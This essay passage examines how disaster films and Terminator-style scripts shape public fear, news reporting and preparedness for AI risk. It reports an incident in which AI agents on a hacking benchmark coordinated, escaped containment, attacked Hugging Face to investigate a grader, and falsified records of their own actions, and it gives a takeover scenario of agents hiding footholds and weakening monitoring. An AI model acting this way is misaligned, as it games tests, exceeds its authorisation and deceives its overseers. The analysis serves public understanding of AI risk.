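*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to a true fear appeal, because Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international halt. A reader might agree that a halt would work but think governments would never accept one. Witte's model predicts that the more the story of Sable frightens this reader, the less he will do. Tannenbaum's results suggest that the story would still make him slightly more likely to act.

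### What climate stories did to their audiences

Researchers have tested the effects of disaster fiction more thoroughly for climate change than for AI. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate at Yale, treated the release as a natural experiment. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes two national surveys of Americans, one a week before the release and another four weeks later. The second survey included extra filmgoers.

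Leiserowitz's *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later account of the study, reports that 83 per cent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who hadn't. Filmgoers were also more willing to support climate policies and more often said they would change their own behaviour. Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* reports, for example, that they more often said their next car would be fuel-efficient. The differences remained after Leiserowitz allowed for demographic and political factors, but people who were already worried about the climate may have been keener to see the film, and their politics would only partly reflect that worry. The surveys also measured intentions, and nobody checked which cars people bought.

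Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale". About a tenth of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised national concern by only about one percentage point. National polls can't isolate the film's effect. Gallup found that 28 per cent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in March 2003, 36 per cent in March 2006 and 41 per cent a year later. The film came out during that rise, but so did Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, and Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005.

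*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) avoided part of the selection problem by surveying 301 filmgoers at a Norwich cinema before and after they saw the same film. Average concern about climate change rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, and 61 per cent of viewers gave the same answer both times. Viewers also became slightly less inclined to expect climate change in their own lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. The film seems to have made the threat look both worse and less likely, perhaps because viewers found a sudden ice age hard to believe. An AI film with an equally implausible disaster could have the same effect.

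Only 4.3 per cent of the viewers in Norwich said there was no point in doing anything, while 44 per cent said they would do more than they already did. Fifteen per cent wanted to act but didn't know enough about how, and just 2.7 per cent said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the viewers. Some said the film had led them to recycle more, while others said their concern had soon faded. Some also complained that the film had missed a chance to suggest what people could do. These answers fit Witte's view that people need a remedy, but they don't suggest that leaving one out makes many people despair.

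Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to six websites about global warming around the American release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Traffic was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Several environmental organisations didn't launch their special pages until release day, so they missed the first week or so of this interest. A film may therefore help most by prompting people to look for information, but others need to have that information ready in time.

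*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first controlled experiment on climate fiction. The experiment used Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", a short story set in a parched American West, and Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realist short story set aboard an aeroplane. The readers were Americans whose earlier answers put them in the middle of the range of opinion on global warming, as either "concerned" or "cautious". Both stories made readers slightly more worried and more inclined to think that warming would harm them personally. A month later, the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

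Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* suggests that novels might have stronger and longer-lasting effects, and that people need to meet a message repeatedly for it to stick. That is plausible, and the role of repetition would help the case for AI films, which people often encounter in jokes and headlines. But the experiment tested beliefs, not actions. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018), an earlier survey of 161 American readers of climate fiction, found that what readers did with their new awareness depended on which ideas about effective action were already in circulation. Schneider-Mayerson also worried that the books mostly left readers with intensely negative emotions, which could put them off the subject.

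### Rebellion and killer robots

Jones and Paris (2018) tested the resignation thesis more directly in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, which reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The experiments used material from stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers fight an oppressive government. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the fiction reduced people's trust in politics or their sense of political efficacy, but it did make people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

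So the danger may be that audiences learn the wrong remedy. *The Hunger Games* is about rebellion, and people became more willing to excuse something close to that. The finding may not apply to *Terminator 2*, where the heroes bomb a company instead of a government, but the similarity is uncomfortable. Saying that violence can be justified is also very different from committing it. And the experiments don't rule out resignation about AI, since someone can believe she has political influence in general and still feel helpless about AI.

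Films about killer robots give a more relevant test, because people can support or oppose a real policy. Since 2013 a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has sought a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Its opponents accuse it of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects views on these weapons in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

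Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference overall, and neither did reminding people of the films. Carpenter had found the same about the label in an earlier survey and concluded that campaigners were drawing on an existing fear rather than creating one. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they answered the film questions first.

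Devoted viewers' greater opposition could mean that people who dislike autonomous weapons also like science fiction. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got which order. But it appeared only in a small subgroup, may not hold up in another sample, and lasted no longer than the survey. Reminding people of films they saw years ago also can't show what watching those films did to them, since someone may have absorbed a fear of robots at 12 and need no reminder. Still, the devoted viewers had seen machines slaughter people many times, and they showed no sign of resignation and were the most opposed to building such machines.

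### Fear and inevitability in 2026

No experiment has yet tested in this way whether stories of AI takeover make people act or give up. The closest recent test used articles. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral explanations of AI, written either in plainer language or in anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Another 97 people read three articles warning of catastrophic risks, including one that compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards this group had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The results for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive.

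Under Witte's model, the loss of confidence in testing is a bad sign, because the articles made the threat seem larger and one of the main remedies seem weaker. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and asked them in a fixed order. They had no comparison group for these 97 people, so some of the change could have come from the questions. The evidence for a shift in opinion about AI's effect on society is stronger, because they asked that question in the same words both times. But they measured the shift immediately after the reading, and the results for the climate stories suggest it might not have lasted a month.

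The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people think about social issues, has found signs of the fatalism that Vallor describes. A staff member writes in The Contrarian that Americans mostly think of AI as either utopian progress or an unavoidable apocalypse, and that both views make its course seem inevitable. People who think AI is unstoppable see little point in regulating it. She adds that politicians who want regulation reinforce this belief when they say that the Senate moves like a glacier compared with AI. FrameWorks recommends pointing out that people design AI products and that lawmakers can hold those people in check, as they do in other industries, which in Witte's terms is a message about efficacy.

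The article gives no figures for how many people think this way. It says that public attitudes and *Terminator 2* both lead to "the same place", but this resemblance is not evidence that the film shaped the attitudes. The film also fits the argument badly, because its best-known message is that people make their own fate, and its heroes appear to succeed.

People may also fear something quite different from Skynet. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in the 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, followed by another world war in second place, AI harming the political process in third, and AI hurting the economy in seventh. A survey can rank only the fears it includes, so people may worry about takeover as well.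 But the top fears resemble Citrini's memo or an ordinary news bulletin more than a film about killer robots. Heavy users of AI worried less than others, perhaps because using it reassured them or because enthusiasts use it more.

By autumn 2026, opposition to the data centres that run AI was hardening in many American communities, among both Republicans and Democrats, and even some AI executives were calling for limits. This counts against the idea that frightening people about AI simply leaves them passive. Doom stories could still discourage some people who would otherwise have acted, but this would be hard to detect because nobody counts the people who stay at home. Residents may also oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, rather than because they fear catastrophe.

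The timing makes it hard to credit the films with these demands. In Gallup polling quoted in The Contrarian, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent. *The Terminator* was 40 years old in 2024, so the films can't by themselves explain such a sudden change. Real products, job worries and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are more obvious causes. The films could still have influenced how people understood those events, making some quicker to demand action and others quicker to despair. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who grew up with the films to otherwise similar people who didn't, but the second group may be small in the United States.

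## How news reports of real AI incidents borrow from films

Most people heard about the Hugging Face break-in from journalists, who had a few minutes to explain something few in their audience had experienced. Some used *The Terminator* to explain it. A film can supply a script, a stock sequence of roles and events that people use to interpret a new situation.

Scripts are usually helpful. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who developed the idea in the 1970s, often used restaurants as an example. People who hear that a man ordered lobster and left a large tip assume that he ate the lobster and enjoyed it, though nobody said so.

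News stories also leave gaps, which readers fill from plots they already know. If a headline says an AI has "escaped" from a laboratory, the word reminds readers of stories in which something dangerous breaks out of its cage. They assume the AI wanted its freedom and resents the people who locked it up, which suggests that it should be hunted down. The same event might be reported as a company's test software getting onto the internet through a badly secured server, and readers would then think of an industrial accident and wonder who was in charge.

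### Looters in New Orleans

A study of Hurricane Katrina suggests how much harm the wrong story can do. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) examined reports in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* from 29 August 2005, when the storm struck, to 11 September. It looked for frames, which are the patterns people use to interpret events and a broader category than scripts.

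Sociologists have known since the 1960s that people mostly behave well in disasters. They rarely panic, they rescue their neighbours, and looting is unusual and done in secret. Disaster films tend to show the opposite, and Tierney and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue that the films help sustain false beliefs about how people behave. Reporters can also unintentionally keep these beliefs from being corrected by crediting the National Guard when it arrives "to prevent looting" and no looting follows.

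Newspapers first described the scene in New Orleans as something like a riot, then as something like the war in Iraq. Journalists passed on stories, later found to be groundless, of murder and child rape in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands of people were sheltering. The captions in one widely circulated set of photographs described black people as "looting" goods and white people as "finding" them.

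Officials acted on the same picture of the city. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, had put search and rescue first, but within three days of the storm she and the mayor ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead. Tierney and colleagues say this directly affected the survival chances of people still stranded. At the convention centre, military police searched hundreds of evacuees for guns and drugs before sending them back inside to wait for buses. More than 72,000 troops eventually joined the response, a record for an American natural disaster.

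Tierney and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They chose examples they considered typical instead of counting stories, and nobody yet knew how much looting had happened. Some of the wildest claims came from officials, so it is hard to say who misled whom. The police superintendent told reporters that armed thugs had taken over the convention centre, and the mayor may have heard the rumours from his own police before he read them in a newspaper. Films are only one possible source of the riot story, and racial prejudice explains the photo captions better. Still, officials took rescuers off their work because of a threat that was at the very least exaggerated.

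### Facebook's bots and an imaginary drone

Two earlier AI stories show how easily news reports can slip into a film plot. In June 2017, Facebook researchers published an experiment in which chatbots bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. Part of the training didn't reward the bots for using proper English, so they drifted into phrases like "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the set-up. By the end of July, headlines around the world said Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as pulling the plug. The headlines had presented the bots' bad grammar as a conspiracy and a routine adjustment as a panicked shutdown, like the attempt to shut down Skynet in the Terminator films.

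In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused it permission to fire, so it killed the operator. When it began losing points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published his account under a heading about whether Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, was already here, and news organisations reported the simulation as real. The Air Force denied running any such test. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

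Anyone who had seen *The Terminator* could find the drone story plausible without asking for the test results. But Hamilton also said the outcome was realistic, and his example illustrates a real problem, since a system rewarded for a score may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. Reporters who dropped the story after learning it was hypothetical lost a good explanation of what happened three years later.

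### "Skynet Day"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An Associated Press article carried by WTOP calls the next day, 22 July, "Skynet Day" and describes the name as the new shorthand. It compares the break-in to the alien queen working out how to use a lift in *Aliens* and the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park*. It describes films like these as stories in which people advance technology until it becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic for humanity".

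The fullest accounts of what happened came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. On the same day METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, released *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it wrote with Redwood Research. The table compares the film plot with these reports.

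| | The film plot | The August reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | One machine | About 1,200 agents on a message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| What set it off | The machine became self-aware | Test tasks that agents could not complete |
| Aim | To survive by destroying humanity | To get a passing mark |
| Timing | One fateful moment | About ten weeks, from May to July |
| What people did | Panicked and tried to pull the plug | Ran the tests without key monitors and missed early warnings |

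The phrase "Skynet Day" recalls *Terminator 2*, in which a machine wakes up at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Nothing like that happened on 22 July 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour behind the attack went back to the spring. On 12 May an agent in training could not find a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet without permission, and around that time an OpenAI team saw some of this happening. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI made repairs after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July. A story about a sudden awakening makes it easy to miss that OpenAI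 could have prevented the attack at several points.

The test measured hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software in a specified way and bring back some data as proof. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those probably can't be solved at all. But the agents seldom gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

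The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating. But they had read about the test online and believed that an automated marker would also check how they had got each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marker worked, which would be an unusual motive for a film villain. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answers, so hundreds of agents had broken into another company to investigate a check that did not exist.

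For these tests, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It also had software that checks agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on the tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

*Ex Machina* is a less apt comparison than it first appears. In the NPR segment by Nadworny and colleagues, Brumfiel picked the film because its ending shows viewers that they never knew what the robot was thinking. He was right that nobody had predicted what the agents would do, but the agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI could have read it at the time. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

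Some of the AP's simplifications reflect how little anyone outside OpenAI knew in July. Hugging Face had at first blamed "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she was wrong to expect only a few agents and to think they were trying to steal the answers. But the AP article describes a single model escaping, even though OpenAI had already said in its first announcement that more than one was involved.

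By the time NPR broadcast its segment in September, Brumfiel knew that about 1,200 agents had taken part and that they had been trying to complete a task. He still talked about *Ex Machina* and HAL, but he described the incident correctly. Film scripts may therefore distort coverage most in the first few days, when journalists have few facts to check them against. Two pieces of journalism can't establish this, but coverage of New Orleans followed the same pattern, with false reports first and more careful articles appearing about two weeks after the storm.

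### What the film plot got right

The AP article concedes that Skynet "is not at hand", but some of the films' plot matches what happened. The agents got out of an environment meant to contain them and attacked a company that no human had told them to attack. OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in.

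They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small, successful falsifications, most of them obvious tests of the method. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss of control possible. So a viewer of *The Terminator* who concluded in July that an AI had escaped its makers' control was right about something important.

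Hostility is harder to find. The agents falsified records to fool the automated marker, but METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive people. Unlike Skynet, the group included dissenters. Some refused to take part, and one of them wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents did call themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", which suits a news story, but the words show only that they were keeping track of one another. OpenAI's account mentions no resistance when staff began shutting down the tests, whereas Skynet starts a nuclear war when people try to shut it down.

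Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, corrects the film but is also alarmed by the incident. She thinks that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. From there they could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring until they controlled the company's work.

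Her percentage is an impression, and other experts might give a very different figure. But she does say that she is judging how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived. The incident went well beyond the earlier cases on all four. If she is right, *The Terminator* is a poor description of what happened in July 2026 but gives a rough idea of where such incidents could lead. Her version would start with control of a company's computers, and missiles might be involved only much later.

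Anyone who uses the August reports to correct the films should also consider how those reports were produced. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed date from 7 July or later, so its report contains little about the warnings OpenAI had missed before then. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not check the company's own report. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol may have made the agents look better than they were.

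OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Nothing published so far contradicts this, but an account of an industrial accident also follows a familiar story. That story suits OpenAI because it draws attention to faulty procedures and away from the managers who chose to run such tests without the monitors.

### How people describe AI in general

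Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed AI coverage on a much larger scale. They used computers to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic, and conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that people argue about whether AI gets its abilities from its designers' rules or from sheer scale, whether it is a tool or has something like a mind, and whether to slow its development.

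A story about Skynet implies an answer to the second question before the reader has any facts, because Skynet clearly has a mind. This can affect how people assign responsibility, which Anthis and colleagues identify as one of the difficulties that lead people to rely on frames. A tool's maker is responsible for what the tool does, but people may blame a machine that has a mind of its own. Anthis and colleagues also warn that it is hard to promote a nuanced position when people fall back on a familiar frame. A nuanced explanation such as "about 1,200 agents were trying to pass a broken test" may therefore be hard to get across.

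However, news coverage of AI has never been limited to the takeover plot. Anthis and colleagues describe a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI but also hope for benefits such as better healthcare. They also describe work by Gilardi and colleagues, who propose four narratives in AI news: existential risk, the case for building AI as fast as possible, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks.

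Anthis and colleagues' data end in 2024, so they don't include coverage of the Hugging Face incident. To study that coverage, somebody would need to collect the articles and record how each one describes who acted, why, who was at fault and what should happen next. If articles that mention a film are more likely than others to describe a single machine with a grudge, even among articles published on the same day and based on the same announcement, the films are probably influencing the reporting.

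### Blame and remedies

The film plot is most likely to mislead people about whom to blame. Johnson and Verdicchio warn that people debating AI risk can mistake human autonomy for the machine's. They want the term "AI system" to cover the people involved as well as the software. By that definition, the system that attacked Hugging Face included the staff who let a test continue on 27 June. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But a company can be negligent without malice, and that negligence is easier to overlook when a story portrays the machine as malicious.

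Remedies can go wrong for the same reason. The August reports suggest letting agents abandon a hopeless task without penalty and monitoring every test, which are less dramatic measures than destroying the machine or never building it, as people who picture Skynet will want to do. OpenAI says that after the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. METR also wants independent researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether the company's fixes would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

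People who wanted to stop the machines because of a film had poor reasons, but their drastic remedy wasn't foolish. OpenAI also chose to pause some of its training for a while after the incident, and it kept its largest planned run on hold into late August.

Officials have sometimes borrowed from *The Terminator* with more care. According to the AP article, in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that machines might be able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. He used the film to raise a question that lawyers and governments can answer, and that doesn't depend on machines becoming self-aware. The Pentagon had already issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, but the phrase probably helped outsiders see what the policy was about.

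Other comparisons obscure the human decisions. Lavender is an Israeli system that scores people by how likely they are to be militants, and the same article quotes a Reddit user who responded to news of it by saying that Skynet was here. Israel's military says that its analysts examine targets independently. Checking that claim would require knowing how long an officer spends on each name and who set the threshold. Comparing Lavender to Skynet draws attention away from these questions, because Skynet acts without human officers.

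With the Skynet comparison, readers who had never heard of a cybersecurity test could quickly understand that software had done something serious without instructions. Public attention can also help bring out the facts. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, other AI executives were demanding details, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published about a month later. These executives hardly needed a comparison with a film to see that the incident mattered, though. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

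A mention of Skynet may also do less harm than critics fear. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI as if it were a person made little or no difference to readers' opinions, although a whole film plot might have a larger effect than a few human-sounding verbs. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts about Hugging Face, but mentioning *The Terminator* in the opening paragraph for only one group. They could then ask both groups who was responsible and what should change, and check a week later who had read more about it. If the *Terminator* group blamed OpenAI less but read more afterwards, editors would have a hard choice. Meanwhile, editors could keep the film in the headline and describe the unfinished tasks and missing monitors in the first paragraph.

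## Preparing for the wrong disaster

Films that affect how people interpret a disaster can also affect which disasters they prepare for. If a government uses money and staff to prepare for a memorable danger, it can't use them to prepare for a more likely one. A story could therefore leave a society worse prepared overall, even if everything it conveyed about the disaster it depicts were true.

### Why imagined events seem likelier

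The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman coined the term "availability heuristic" for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people said most of them were more common in first place. Words that start with K, such as "king", come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, such as "joke", because people search their memory for words by first letter.

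The availability heuristic usually works, since common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when an event is memorable for some other reason. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a survey in which people thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. It also describes an experiment in which Karyn Riddle assigned people to watch different television programmes. Those who saw the most vivid violence, and saw it most often, gave higher estimates of how much crime there was.

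Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even if people haven't seen it on a screen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Other psychologists had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, but Carroll's students were just as affected if they only imagined it.

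Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. So the effect of imagining something is not entirely reliable, and these students answered only minutes after imagining the season.

Imagining a disaster can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) shows that the effect depends on how easy the disease is to imagine. People who struggle to picture an illness may take the difficulty as a sign that they won't catch it. If the same is true of AI, asking people to imagine a slow loss of human influence could make them less worried about it, because it is hard to picture.

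### How added detail makes a story more convincing

A story also makes a disaster seem more likely by explaining how it happens. But a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood from any cause, because the second category includes the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

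Professionals made the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The forecasters also thought a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption was less likely (0.22 per cent) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 per cent).

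Tversky and Kahneman think people start by asking how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. A breakdown in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

But it isn't obvious which group was further from the truth. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory estimates. Those who read about Poland may have been reminded of a danger the others had overlooked, in which case 0.14 per cent was too low. A good disaster story could correct people's neglect of a risk in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

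One of their reasons, which is particularly relevant to AI, is that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a machine revolt requires six steps, each 90 per cent likely once the one before has happened. The whole chain has a 53 per cent chance. If an electricity network has 100 independent weak points, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. The revolt is less likely, but it would make a much better film, and no single weak point in the network seems worth worrying about.

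People make fewer of these errors when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. In this version, 65 per cent of students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100 fell into each group, 25 per cent made the same mistake, and 11 per cent did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* could likewise estimate in how many of 100 possible futures a company loses control of its AI, and in how many of those it happens the way the story describes.

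### Treating films as history

Long before he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept answering his arguments about AI with films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he accepts that hardly anyone believes the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But he thinks people reason as though the events had happened on another planet. For example, someone hears a proposal to build a very clever AI and replies that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He made the same mistake himself when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that the character had never existed.

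Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that a novelist can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another a 45 per cent chance, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in every detail. The choice also has to be entertaining. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as observing that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

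Yudkowsky also argues that most of the work in answering a hard question goes into finding the possibilities worth considering. In the game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so twenty answers can identify one object among about a million. A player who opens by asking whether the object is a trombone has almost certainly wasted a turn. He thinks people make the same mistake when they begin by asking whether AI will put humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. Even if they conclude that it won't, they have spent the conversation on robot armies and who would win.

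This argument is convincing against using films as evidence but less so against starting from them, because a player who hears about a trombone may go on to think of other instruments. Yudkowsky supports his claim that films distort judgement partly with priming experiments, many of which researchers have failed to replicate. Imagination may be more helpful when combined with facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports research in which people judged the risks of Covid-19 better after imagining the consequences of an infection and receiving accurate information.

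In another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky tells readers to count the details that their favourite futurists attach to a prediction. His own story of Sable also has many details. He and Nate Soares rightly warn that they don't expect events to follow it, but the warning may not stop readers from finding the story more likely after imagining it. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining an election result, and they still came to think it was more likely.

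The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, is more forgiving. He was responding to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had asked why the AI safety community seemed to be split between people worried about biased content and people who had seen *The Terminator* too many times. Drezner replies that people understand a new problem by recalling similar ones, and history offers hardly any examples of a technology threatening to end the world. The best real comparison he had found was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Experts also reason by analogy, and Drezner notes that the investor Ian Hogarth mentioned *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about advanced AI. He is surprised that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

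If Drezner is right, people should rely less on films as real incidents accumulate. "Skynet Day" suggests that their reliance hadn't fallen by July 2026, though few similar incidents had come before the Hugging Face break-in.

Real precedents can also mislead. Kitzmann and Mistele quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that managers tended to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. A company that prepared only for another Hugging Face incident would be prepared only for agents that stop when staff shut down the tests. Fiction has an advantage here because it can depict disasters worse than any on record.

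### A budget for three disasters

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm a vivid story could do. A town faces three possible disasters in the next ten years, all equally bad. The chance of a volcanic eruption is 1 per cent, of an epidemic 2 per cent and of a flood 3 per cent. The council has a budget of 100 and divides it in proportion to the chances. Then everyone sees a thrilling film about a volcano, and an eruption seems six times as likely as before.

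Some of what the council buys to prepare for the volcano, such as sirens and evacuation buses, would also help in a flood. Suppose half the volcano money goes to such things. In the last two columns of the table, that half also counts as protection against floods.

| | Real chance | Spending before the film | Spending after the film | Protection before the film | Protection after the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
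| Volcano | 1% | 17 | 55 | 17 | 55 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 33 | 18 | 33 | 18 |
| Flood | 3% | 50 | 27 | 58 | 55 |

The film leads the town to cut flood spending by almost half, but protection against floods falls only from 58 to 55. If 60 per cent of the volcano money also helped in a flood, protection wouldn't fall at all. Sirens and buses don't treat disease, so the town loses nearly half its protection against an epidemic. The harm from preparing for the wrong disaster therefore depends on transfer, which here means how much preparing for one kind of emergency helps in another.

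It also depends on whether the budget is fixed. If the film frightened the council into raising the budget from 100 to 184, spending on epidemics and floods would be at least as high as before, even though more than half the money went to preparing for the volcano.

Something like this may have happened in the United States. In 2003 the government moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security, created in response to the September 2001 attacks. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many critics said the focus on terrorism had left FEMA less able to deal with storms. But imagining the right disaster was not enough either. In July 2004 officials held an exercise in which a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans, but they had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck.

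### AI dangers with and without a plot

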